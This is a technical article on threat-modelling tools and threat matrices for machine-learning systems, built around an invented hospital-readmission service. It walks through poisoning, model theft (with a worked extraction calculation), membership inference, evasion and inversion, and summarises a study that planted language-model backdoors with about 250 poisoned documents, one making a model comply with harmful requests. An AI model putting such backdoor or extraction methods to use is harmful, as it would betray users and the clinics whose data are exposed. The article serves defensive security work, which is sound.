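# Threat-modelling tools and threat matrices for machine-learning systems: what they cover and what they miss

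## Threat modelling and the attacks on machine-learning systems

Threat modelling is a structured search of a system's design for ways to attack it and for countermeasures. Software teams try to do it before they build the system, when changes are easier to make. The standard methods were developed for web applications and corporate networks, where attackers want to read files without permission or take a server down. A system that learns from data has those weaknesses and some of its own. Whoever supplies training examples can change what the system learns, and someone who can only send it queries can sometimes work out whose records were used to train it.

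Several free tools help find threats. Some draw diagrams of the system, and some generate threats from rules. Others are catalogues of known attacks, including threat matrices, which sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker gets it). The tools vary widely in how well they handle attacks on machine learning.

Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack popularised: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The team answers the first question with a diagram and the second with a list of threats, each tied to some part of the diagram. For the third, the team decides what to do about each threat, and accepting the risk is a legitimate decision. For the fourth, the team checks that the diagram matches what the engineers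 built and that the countermeasures hold when someone tries to get past them.

The phrase "threat modelling machine learning" has more than one meaning. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, separates threats to a machine-learning system, such as model theft or prompt injection (inserting instructions into the text a language model reads), from threats from the system, such as the phishing emails it can write. The five attacks below are all threats to the system.

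### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

The team usually draws the system as a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The team then adds trust boundaries, which are lines between parties or zones that it trusts differently. Data flows that cross a trust boundary deserve closer scrutiny than those that don't.

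A diagram can also show that something is missing. The Shostack + Friends Blog has three sketches of where training data come from, drawn alike on the left so that the differences on the right stand out. One sketch shows Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. According to the blog, the sketch probably gets the mechanism wrong, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model at every message. But it still shows that no process between Twitter and the model checked the quality of the data.

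With the diagram done, the team needs some way of asking what can go wrong at each element. STRIDE, a mnemonic from Microsoft, offers six kinds of threat:

- spoofing: posing as someone else
- tampering: altering data or code
- repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove it took place
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have

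A common convention assigns STRIDE threat categories to each type of element. External entities get spoofing and repudiation, processes get all six categories, and data flows and data stores get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Data stores that hold logs also get repudiation.

### The clinic example

The clinic example is an invented service, meant as a shared test case for tools that have little else in common. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. Clinics send it patient records to learn from, and later send it queries about new patients.

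The diagram has two external entities, the clinics and a public model hub, which is a website where anyone can publish trained models for others to download. It has three processes: ingestion and labelling, which cleans the records and marks each patient as readmitted or not; the training job; and the prediction service. Its two stores are the training data and a model registry that holds finished models. Eight data flows connect these elements.

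| Flow | From | To | Carries | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinics | Ingestion and labelling | Patient records | Around the clinics |
| 2 | Ingestion and labelling | Training data | Labelled records | None |
| 3 | Training data | Training job | Labelled records | None |
| 4 | Model hub | Training job | A pretrained model | Around the hub |
| 5 | Training job | Model registry | The trained model | None |
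| 6 | Model registry | Prediction service | The released model | Between training and serving |
| 7 | Clinics | Prediction service | Queries | Around the clinics |
| 8 | Prediction service | Clinics | Answers | Around the clinics |

Five of the eight flows cross a boundary. The registry is on the training side of the boundary between training and serving, so a model crosses that boundary when the prediction service loads it.

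Under the convention above, STRIDE yields 52 prompts for this diagram: 4 for the external entities, 18 for the processes, 6 for the stores and 24 for the flows. A typical prompt is "tampering, clinics to ingestion". It shows the team where to look, but they must already know what a hostile clinic could achieve by tampering with records that will be used to train a model.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

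*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the nearest thing to a common reference for attacks on machine-learning systems and for names that different teams can share. It sets out a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The final 2025 edition is numbered NIST AI 100-2 E2025, and its guidance is voluntary.

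Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as the clinic example, apart from generative ones. They sort the attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by what the attacker wants: to make the system unusable (availability), to make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or to extract something confidential (privacy). They also sort by access, using six capabilities:

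- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs at deployment
- control of the source code
- query access, meaning the right to send inputs and see the answers
- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker may alter training examples but not their labels

Threat models separately classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between.

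NIST first published the guidelines in January 2024. When it finalised them in the 2025 edition, it added an index that numbers each class of attack. The five attacks that matter for the clinic example correspond to index entries as follows.

| Attack | Entry in NIST's index | Least access needed | Place in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 (availability), .023 (backdoor), .024 (targeted), with further entries for clean-label forms | Control of some training data | Flow 1 |
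| Model theft | NISTAML.031 (model extraction) | Query access, or a copy of the file | Flows 7 and 8; the registry and flow 6 |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Query access | Flows 7 and 8 |
| Evasion | NISTAML.022, and .025 for black-box forms | Control of an input | Flow 7 |
| Model inversion | Within NISTAML.032 (reconstruction) | Query access or the parameters | Flows 7 and 8; the registry |

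The match is imperfect for model theft. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble conventional hacking to conventional security taxonomies, so the index has a number for copying a model through its outputs but not for stealing the model file.

NIST (2026) released the initial public draft of SP 2400-102, the successor to the 2025 edition, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's notice, the document focuses on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through software tools, and includes a new index for those attacks. The draft's abstract uses "SI" where the earlier edition used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence". Since NIST may still revise the draft,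 the 2025 numbers are safer to cite.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In the clinic example, the attacker must be one of the clinics or have broken into one. The service labels the records, so this attacker chooses the records but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this the clean-label case and consider it more realistic, though a clean-label backdoor typically takes more poisoned samples.

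Poisoning can do several kinds of damage. Availability poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, and the team will usually notice because the standard accuracy measures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a few chosen patients and leaves those measures almost unchanged. A backdoor ties a wrong prediction to a trigger, such as an odd combination of billing codes, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Backdoors require control of both the training data and the later inputs. A clinic could control both, because flows 1 and 7 in the diagram start there.

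Earlier work on language models had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. With three random seeds for each configuration, they trained 72 models in total.

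The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a stretch of text is, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. One earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

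The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with little effort, but not that the backdoor survives into a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining outlast realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant. The figure of 250 is not an estimate for a readmission model, which is far smaller and learns from tables. The result does cast doubt on the argument that a clinic supplying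 a tiny share of the records can do only a tiny amount of harm. If the number of poisoned records matters more than their share here too, a larger training set would do little to protect the other clinics.

A model that arrives from the hub through flow 4 may already have a backdoor in its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues class this related attack separately, as model poisoning through the supply chain, because the attacker never touches the service's training data.

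### Model theft

An attacker who gets into the registry can copy the model file. Model extraction needs only flows 7 and 8, because the attacker builds a working copy of the model from the answers to their queries.

For some models this is school algebra. Suppose the prediction service uses logistic regression on 40 numerical features that the clinic fills in. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The squeezing is reversible:

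ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀

The attacker chose every *x* and can compute the left-hand side from the answer, so the only unknowns are the 40 weights and the constant. Each query gives one linear equation in these 41 unknowns. If 41 queries give independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others, exactly one set of values for the weights and the constant satisfies them all.

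The simplest choice is to send one query with every feature at zero and then 40 more, each with a single feature set to one. If the all-zero query returns 0.12, *b* is ln(0.12/0.88), or −1.99. Suppose the first feature counts hospital admissions in the past year, and setting it to one returns 0.18. Since ln(0.18/0.82) is −1.52, the weight on that feature is the difference between −1.52 and *b*, or 0.48. Thirty-nine more subtractions give the other weights. If the service rejects such implausible patients, the attacker can use realistic ones instead and solve the equations together.

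The calculation needs exact probabilities. If 0.12 and 0.18 are rounded to two decimals, the weight could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.56, and the attacker must send more queries to narrow the range. If the service returns only "high risk" or "low risk", the attacker can't write the equations and has to search for the inputs at which the answer changes.

Vassilev and colleagues credit Tramèr and co-workers with the first such thefts, from online services that ran logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. They also cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible. These findings are compatible. In a neural network, many different sets of weights compute the same function (swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged), so an attacker can never identify the original weights from the answers alone. Logistic regression doesn't have this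 ambiguity. For more complex models, the realistic aim is a copy that performs about as well. Limits on the number of queries slow an attacker down, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a well-resourced one can get around them.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means finding out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the model in the clinic example had been trained only on the records of heart-failure patients, anyone who found out that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the neighbour had heart failure.

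The attacker needs query access to the model and the person's record, or a good guess at it. Training reduces a model's errors on the records it sees, so the model tends to be slightly more accurate on those records than on others. In the simplest attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker submits the record, compares the model's prediction with the patient's actual outcome, and infers that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker trains "shadow models", imitations of the target model built with and without particular records, to learn how a model behaves in each case. The LiRA attack uses a moderate number of shadow models to run a statistical test on each record.

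An attack can be useless on most people and still damaging to a few. Take one that flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members (rates chosen for the arithmetic), and use it on a person with a prior chance of 1% of being in the data. Among 100,000 such people, 1,000 are members and 99,000 are not. The attack flags 100 of the members and 99 of the others. A flagged person is therefore a member with probability 100/199, or about 50%. In the form of Bayes' rule:

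(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, this attack classifies only 55% correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. A different attack could reach the same 55% by flagging 55% of members and 45% of non-members, but its flag would raise the same person's probability of being a member only from 1% to 1.2%. A clinic that asks a vendor about membership inference should therefore ask for the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, because average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two attacks.

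Of the attacks on machine-learning systems, membership inference has the most principled defence, differential privacy. This method adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can change the resulting model by much, which mathematically limits how well any membership inference attack can work. It usually reduces the model's accuracy to some extent. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training records.

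### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer, without altering the training data. The attacker only needs control over their own queries. A white-box attacker can calculate which change to the input moves the output furthest, while a black-box attacker has to search for it by querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, craft an input against it and send that input to the real model, since such inputs often work on both.

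Extraction makes evasion easy. Suppose a clinic has the stolen weights from the calculation above, and the service requires costly follow-up care for any patient whose risk is 20% or more. For a patient who scores 30%, the clinic can use the weights to work out that removing one past admission from the query lowers the score to 21%, and that removing two lowers it to 14%, where follow-up care is no longer required.

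Evasion is hard to classify under any of STRIDE's six categories because nothing in flow 7 looks wrong during the attack. The sender is a genuine client, the query is well formed, and nobody has altered it in transit.

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to prefer crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. A threat model that covers only attackers who compute gradients would miss them.

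### Model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. In the classic form, which Vassilev and colleagues place under data reconstruction, the attacker recovers a representative of a class, such as "readmitted", by searching for the input that the model most strongly classifies as belonging to it. They note that the result resembles the training data without reproducing any of it.

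The harm depends on who is in the class. In face recognition, a class may be one person, and its representative is that person's face. In the clinic example, the class combines thousands of patients, and for a logistic regression the search reveals little more than whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, such as that more past admissions raise it.

Stronger reconstruction attacks exist, but they require more access or knowledge. One recovers actual training records from the parameters of a neural network that sorts inputs into two classes, so an attacker in the clinic example would need the model file from the registry. Another requires the attacker to already know every other record in the training set. A more plausible worry for a clinic is attribute inference, a related attack in which someone who knows most of a patient's record uses the model to infer a sensitive field.

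### Three grades of coverage

Each of these attacks can be *named*, *prompted* or *absent* in a tool or catalogue. An attack is named if the tool states it, under any label. It is prompted if the tool gives only a general category from which an expert could work out the attack. It is absent if the tool does neither. A threat card that reads "an attacker submits crafted records to corrupt the model" names data poisoning, while the word "tampering" beside flow 1 only prompts it. Data poisoning is absent from a checklist of password rules.

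The grades are judgements based on reading each tool's rules or text, not on trials with users. "Prompted" is the grade that varies most, because it depends on what the expert knows. For example, when a tool lists "information disclosure" beside flow 8, where the service returns its answers, a security engineer who doesn't know about membership inference will think of an eavesdropper and encrypt the connection. That stops the eavesdropper, but the clinic is entitled to every answer it receives and can still use them for membership inference.

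## OWASP Threat Dragon: the diagram, STRIDE and the AI threat cards

Threat Dragon is a free, open-source program for drawing data flow diagrams and attaching threats to the shapes in them. It comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit whose volunteers maintain many of the free tools and checklists that web developers rely on. Mike Goodwin started the project, and OWASP dates the first alpha version to October 2015. The program gives a team a drawing surface, a choice of threat categories and a place to record its decisions. Because it adds little to the method described above, it is a fair test of how well STRIDE alone works on a machine-learning system.

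Threat Dragon runs in a browser or as a desktop application. According to OWASP's *Threat Dragon version 2.0*, the desktop version saves threat models only on the user's disk, while the web version can also save them in a code repository such as GitHub or GitLab. A finished threat model lists the service's open weaknesses, so a team should check who can read that repository.

### Building the model

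The user starts with a blank diagram and places actors (Threat Dragon's name for external entities), processes and stores on it, then connects them with data flows and adds trust boundaries. The clinic example needs 15 elements (two actors, three processes, two stores and eight flows), plus its trust boundaries.

Each shape's properties depend on its type. OWASP's *Threat generation* for version 1 of the program lists "Provides authentication" as a property of actors, and "Is encrypted" and "Is over a public network" as properties of data flows. In the clinic example, the user would tick both flow properties on flows 1, 7 and 8, which run between the clinics and the service.

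The user can also mark an element as out of scope and give a reason. Threat Dragon then draws it with a dashed outline and disables the button for adding threats to it. Teams are tempted to mark every actor this way because they can't control outsiders. In the clinic example, that would exclude the model hub, and the team would have to remember to record the risk of a backdoored pretrained model elsewhere, such as on flow 4.

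To record a threat, the user selects an element and fills in a form. A title and a threat type are required. The form also has room for a status, a priority, and either the countermeasure or the reason the threat doesn't apply. OWASP explains in the program's early documentation that elements with open threats appear in red so that the team can see where work remains.

A rule engine can fill in some of this. It makes suggestions by element, based only on the type of shape, and by context, based on the properties the user has set. The user accepts or ignores each suggestion. Many of the context rules come from OWASP's list of automated threats to web applications, which covers bot activity such as trying stolen passwords or scraping content. Scraping is the threat on that list closest to model extraction. Older tutorials can mislead because OWASP left the suggestions out when it rewrote the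 program for version 2.0. It restored them in version 2.3.0, according to OWASP's *Releases*.

Version 2.6.0 was the latest in June 2026. The release notes reproduced in OWASP's *Threat-Dragon-ng*, a listing for people who install the program on Windows, give two main additions. These are a diagram type called "EoP Games", for threats that come from card games, and reusable templates, which work in the web version and with GitHub. Most of the other changes are fixes, including one for a bug that could lose changes to a diagram when the user saved from the desktop menu.

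### The STRIDE prompts

Threat Dragon gives 54 STRIDE prompts for the clinic example, compared with 52 under the usual convention. The current edition of OWASP's *Threat generation* applies repudiation to every store, along with tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Schematex, a diagram library with its own STRIDE analysis, adds repudiation only to stores that hold logs or audit records.

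| Element type | Number in the clinic example | STRIDE categories in Threat Dragon | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2 | Spoofing, repudiation | 4 |
| Processes | 3 | All six | 18 |
| Stores | 2 | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | 8 |
| Data flows | 8 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 24 |
| Total | 15 | | 54 |

The two extra prompts are repudiation at the training data and repudiation at the model registry. Neither store holds logs, so a strict reading would drop both prompts, but the one at the training data is useful. If the team discovers poisoned records six months after training, it will want to know which clinic sent them, and that clinic may deny it. The team can't use the store to settle the dispute if it doesn't record where each row came from.

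A list of 54 prompts is long for a diagram this small. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* acknowledges that many or most of the threats the method produces aren't meaningful, and says the value comes from analysing each one. Nearly all the coverage of the five attacks on machine learning comes from seven of the 54 prompts.

| Attack | Prompts that lead to it | What the expert must already know | Grade |
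|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering at flow 1 and at the training data | A genuine clinic can choose records that mislead the training job | Prompted |
| Model theft | Information disclosure at the registry and flow 6 (the file), and at the prediction service and flow 8 (extraction) | Enough answers are sufficient to build a working copy | Prompted |
| Membership inference | Information disclosure at the prediction service and flow 8 | The model tends to make smaller errors on records from its training data | Prompted |
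| Evasion | Tampering at flow 7 | A clinic can work out which false value will move the score | Prompted |
| Model inversion | Information disclosure at the registry, the prediction service and flow 8 | Parameters and answers reveal features of the training data | Prompted |

These grades are all the same, but some attacks are much easier to infer from their prompts than others. Theft of the model file is easy to infer, because any security engineer who sees "information disclosure" beside a store will ask who can copy its contents. Data poisoning takes one more step of reasoning, because engineers normally understand tampering as an intruder changing somebody else's data, whereas a hostile clinic sends its own records through the proper channel.

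Evasion is the most borderline case, because nobody alters the query at flow 7 in transit. An expert who interprets "tampering" broadly and asks "what if the contents are false?" will still find the attack, which is enough for a grade of "prompted". A stricter grader could reasonably choose "absent".

The privacy attacks have a different problem, which is that too many threats share one category. At flow 8, information disclosure has to cover extraction, membership inference and model inversion as well as ordinary eavesdropping.

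### Attacks through permitted queries

Encryption and logins keep outsiders away from flows 7 and 8, but they don't stop a clinic from drawing conclusions using answers it is entitled to receive.

Suppose the team records the threat "Answers intercepted in transit" on flow 8 in Threat Dragon, enters encryption as the countermeasure and sets the status to mitigated. If no other threat is open on that flow, the red highlight disappears. The record is accurate but incomplete. Three of the five attacks are still possible on flow 8, but the diagram gives the team no reason to look at it again.

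The context rules don't help the team with model extraction. They can check whether a flow is encrypted and whether it runs over a public network, but both properties concern third parties on the line. The difficulty of extraction depends on how many queries a client may send and how precise the answers are. In the logistic regression example above, 41 queries with exact probabilities revealed the whole model, while rounding to two decimals left a wide range of possible values for each weight. Threat Dragon has no property for the query limit or the precision of the answers, so the analyst must write both into the description of the flow.

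Access control also checks requests one at a time. The clinic may send each of the 41 queries, and only the combination amounts to theft. STRIDE has no category for this. A separate OWASP guide to AI security does, and OWASP's *Threats through use* defines the class as threats that occur through normal interaction with a model, by providing input and receiving output. One control it recommends is monitoring use by logging each input with its date, time and user. Such a log could well expose an extraction attempt, since few real patients have a single feature set to one and 39 set to zero.

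Logs would help much less against membership inference. In its simplest form, the attack takes one query per person, and the query is an ordinary patient record. In the logs, a clinic checking whether a patient was in the training data looks the same as a clinic that wants a prediction. The principled defence is differential privacy, which the team has to apply during training.

In Threat Dragon, the threat belongs to flow 8 or the prediction service, but the countermeasure has to be applied in the training job, which other people may own. Those people won't see the threat in their own part of the diagram. The analyst can enter it again at the training job, with a note that points to flow 8.

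None of this requires a change to the program, but someone on the team has to know enough to write the threat. They could, for example, add a threat to the prediction service titled "A clinic copies the model from its answers", with the type "information disclosure" and with rounded probabilities and a query limit as countermeasures.

### Training data inside the model

The diagram makes membership inference and model inversion harder to see. Someone tracing patient records will follow flows 1, 2 and 3 and stop at the training job. Flows 5 and 6 carry a model and flow 8 carries answers, but the diagram gives no sign that either could contain information about patients in the training data. The queries in flow 7 contain patient data, but only about the clinic's own patients.

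Some information from the training data remains in the trained model. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a page from a course on data for AI, explains that models leak private information about their training data whether people can download them or only send them queries. Kantega's *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?*, an article by a Norwegian software consultancy, describes a neural network as in essence becoming its training data. That is too strong for the clinic example if the model is a logistic regression with 41 numbers, which can't hold much about any single patient, though a large neural network can hold far more.

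The analyst can correct the diagram by hand by adding a short label, such as "derived from patient records", to flows 5, 6 and 8 and to the registry. This is enough to change how people interpret the prompts. Information disclosure at the registry then means a possible breach of patient privacy as well as the loss of a valuable file, and the team may decide to give the registry the same protection as the training data.

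The clinic diagram has a second omission: it doesn't distinguish between clinics, because it follows the normal habit of drawing them all as one box. With the labels in place, it now shows patient information leaving that box, passing through flows 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and returning to the same box. The danger is that information about one clinic's patients reaches another clinic, but the diagram makes it look as if the clinics were getting their own data back.

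Drawing two clinics, A and B, makes this visible. The second clinic adds one external entity, which brings two prompts, and a second copy of flows 1, 7 and 8, which brings nine. The total rises from 54 to 65, which makes a meeting noticeably longer. But "information disclosure, prediction service to clinic B" now sits at the end of a path that begins at clinic A, and an engineer with no training in machine learning can see that there is something to ask about. Adding the second clinic is probably the most useful change a team can make to this diagram before consulting any library of AI threats.

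### PLOT4ai

PLOT4ai stands for Practical Library of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence. The privacy engineer Isabel Barberá developed it, inspired by LINDDUN GO, a card deck for finding privacy threats. Each card has a question on one side and recommendations on the other, according to Agile Stationery, a shop that has sold the printed deck. A team works through the questions and keeps the ones it can't answer to its satisfaction.

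The library has grown quickly. Barberá (2025), in *PLOT4AI 2.0*, a talk about the new edition, dates the first version to 2022 and counts 86 threats in it. By June 2025 there were 138, according to the blog post *PLOT4AI*, in eight domains:

- data and data governance
- privacy and data protection
- bias, fairness and discrimination
- safety and environmental impact
- cybersecurity
- ethics and fundamental rights
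- transparency and accessibility
- accountability and oversight

Most of these domains have little to do with attackers. A readmission model that works badly for patients who speak little English is a serious problem, but it can happen without anyone attacking the service. A team looking for attacks on the clinic example should begin with cybersecurity and with privacy and data protection, and leave the other six domains for a different meeting.

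Threat Dragon has supported PLOT4ai in a limited way since version 2.1.2, released in November 2023. When the user chooses PLOT4ai as the diagram type, the threat form lists PLOT4ai's categories in place of STRIDE's. The documentation has a table showing which categories suit which elements but doesn't mention the cards, so the analyst still has to read them on PLOT4ai's website or in the printed deck.

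The categories are also out of date. The table's column headings are the letters T, A, I, S, S, U, E and N, which fit the 86-card edition: technique and processes, accessibility, identifiability and linkability, security, safety, unawareness, ethics and human rights, and non-compliance. They don't fit the eight domains of 2025 because there is no letter for bias or accountability, so anyone using the newer cards has to decide where each one goes.

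Applied to the clinic example, the table allows six categories for each external entity, five for each process and each store, and four for each flow. That makes 12 + 15 + 10 + 32 = 69 prompts. Two categories, security and identifiability and linkability, apply to all 15 elements. (The table has two columns headed S. One covers every type of element and the other only external entities, so the first is presumably security and the second safety.)

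The category "identifiability and linkability" is a better prompt for membership inference than anything in STRIDE. An analyst who sees it beside flow 8 would naturally ask whether someone could connect an answer to a particular person, which is close to the attack. The category also helps with model inversion. For data poisoning, model theft and evasion, the user gets only "security", which is even broader than STRIDE's tampering and information disclosure. The categories alone therefore give some prompt for all five attacks, but only a weak one for these last three.

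The AI threat cards do better than the STRIDE prompts because they name all five attacks. The security cards have separate questions on poisoning, model stealing, membership inference, adversarial examples (the inputs used for evasion) and model inversion. An engineer who has never heard of membership inference will hear of it when somebody reads out the card, but not from working through the STRIDE prompts.

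The team still has to decide which elements of the diagram each card applies to. Checking 138 cards against each of 15 elements would take 2,070 decisions, which no team will make. It is more sensible to consider each card against the whole system, then choose the elements it concerns. For model stealing in the clinic example, those are the registry, flow 6, the prediction service and flow 8. Each choice requires the kind of knowledge in the table of STRIDE prompts above, but a card with an explanation is a much better starting point than a bare category.

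### BIML's risk analysis and Elevation of MLsec

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small American research group, published a risk analysis of machine-learning systems in 2020. The analysis divides the building and running of a generic system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It then lists the risks at each component and adds a tenth group for the system as a whole. It is known as BIML-78 because it lists 78 risks.

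STRIDE sorts threats by the kind of harm, while BIML sorts them by the part of the machine-learning system where they arise. BIML lists risks specific to machine learning under components such as datasets and the model, so an analyst can use the list without deciding whether an odd set of training records counts as tampering.

Elias Brattli Sørensen of Kantega turned the analysis into a card game. *Elevation of MLsec* (Sørensen, 2024) describes it as an extension of Elevation of Privilege, which Adam Shostack built on STRIDE while at Microsoft. In the standard 52-card deck, 48 cards carry a risk and four are wildcards for the players' own ideas. To get four suits, Sørensen reduced BIML's components to datasets, inputs, model and outputs. A few cards come from BIML's later study of language models and from OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications.

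The clinic example fits the suits well. The dataset suit covers ingestion, the training data and flows 1 to 3, and the model suit covers the hub, the training job, the registry and flows 4 to 6. Flow 7 belongs to inputs and flow 8 to outputs. The prediction service doesn't belong to any single suit, because Sørensen didn't create one for inference and put each inference risk in whichever suit it seemed to fit.

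In Elevation of MLsec, players bring a drawing of their system, deal the cards and play as in the trick-taking game Spades, with dataset risks always trumps. Whoever plays a card reads it out and explains how the risk could arise in their system. If the others are convinced, the team records the risk in its issue tracker. The game identifies risks but offers no controls, which PLOT4ai's recommendations could supply.

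There is some evidence that people like the game, but none so far that it makes systems safer. Sørensen tried it on 39 Norwegian IT students, who played for an hour in five groups. Of the 26 who left comments, six found it instructive and six found the explanation of the rules inadequate. The groups had seven or eight players, which was probably a drawback because the game is meant for three to six. Sørensen cautions that results from students may not carry over to industry. He reports that earlier studies of Elevation of Privilege found more discussion and awareness of security but left its effect on actual security unclear.

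The release notes for Threat Dragon 2.6.0 list cards from only one game, OWASP Cornucopia, which covers the security of websites and mobile apps. Elevation of MLsec is not included, although the name "EoP Games" might suggest that it is. In *The Cornucopia of Gamified Threat Modeling*, Sydseter explains that the developers chose the broad name because they hope to add other games, such as the original Elevation of Privilege. Sydseter also announces new Cornucopia suits for language models and AI agents. Those would bring AI threats closer to Threat Dragon, but they wouldn't obviously help with a model that predicts readmissions from tables.

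For now, a team that wants to play online has to do so outside Threat Dragon. Sydseter (2025) announced in *OWASP Cornucopia version 2.3 release* that Elevation of MLsec had become available on Copi, OWASP's website for threat-modelling games. Players have to copy anything they find there into Threat Dragon themselves.

BIML's analysis ranks adversarial examples and data poisoning highest among its top ten risks. It also covers the theft of a model through its inputs and outputs, and the leakage of confidential data that the model absorbed in training. On that basis, the deck names data poisoning, evasion and model theft. Membership inference and model inversion are forms of this leakage, but the description of the general risk doesn't spell out either attack, so they count as prompted. This prompt is much stronger than STRIDE's because it states outright that the model contains training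 data.

| Attack | PLOT4ai categories in Threat Dragon | PLOT4ai cards | Elevation of MLsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Prompted | Named | Named |
| Model theft | Prompted | Named | Named |
| Membership inference | Prompted | Named | Prompted |
| Evasion | Prompted | Named | Named |
| Model inversion | Prompted | Named | Prompted |

The grades for the two decks are provisional because they rest on the risks each library is known to cover, not on a card-by-card comparison. This leaves real room for error in the grade for Elevation of MLsec, since Kantega picked the risks by hand and 48 cards can't hold all 78 of BIML's risks, let alone the additions from elsewhere. In the README for *Elevation of MLsec*, Sørensen warns that the deck doesn't represent the whole analysis and recommends bringing BIML's documents to the session. The grades are easy to check, since the card texts for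 Elevation of MLsec are all in cards.yaml and those for PLOT4ai are in a single JSON file, according to Ecosyste.ms' *plot4ai-library*.

### Getting the cards into the diagram

Threat Dragon keeps existing threats when the user changes the diagram type, so a team can combine these sources in one model. The team could start with STRIDE and go through the 54 prompts, which will turn up ordinary weaknesses such as a registry that everyone in the company can read or a clinic account without a proper login. It could then switch the diagram to PLOT4ai and add the threats it finds with the cards. For risks from Elevation of MLsec, the "Generic" type is the most convenient because it allows any threat type on any element.

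Much of this work is typing. For each card that applies, the analyst has to find the relevant elements, write a title, pick a threat type and copy over the recommendations. OWASP's documentation describes no way for users to add their own rules, though the ability to do so is the main attraction of tools such as pytm and Threagile. The templates in version 2.6.0 may save some of the work. A company that runs several prediction services could draw one diagram that separates the clients and labels everything derived from training data, then use it as the template for each new threat model.

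The analyst also has to judge whether an attack is practical, because the cards don't take the details of a particular service into account. A card on model theft is the same for a service that returns exact probabilities to thousands of anonymous users and for one that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" to twelve hospitals. For the clinic example, someone has to find out how many decimal places the service returns, how many queries a clinic may send in a day, whether one clinic could recognise another's patients, and what kind of model it is. The people who run the prediction service will know some of this and the people who trained the model will know the rest, so both need to take part when the team decides which threats to leave open.

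## Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, pytm and Threagile: threats generated by rules

Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, pytm and Threagile mainly work by comparing a description of the system with a stored set of rules and listing every threat whose conditions the system meets. Teams can add their own rules to all three. Threat Dragon's rule engine does the same on a small scale, but the analyst still does most of the writing.

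### From a description to a list of threats

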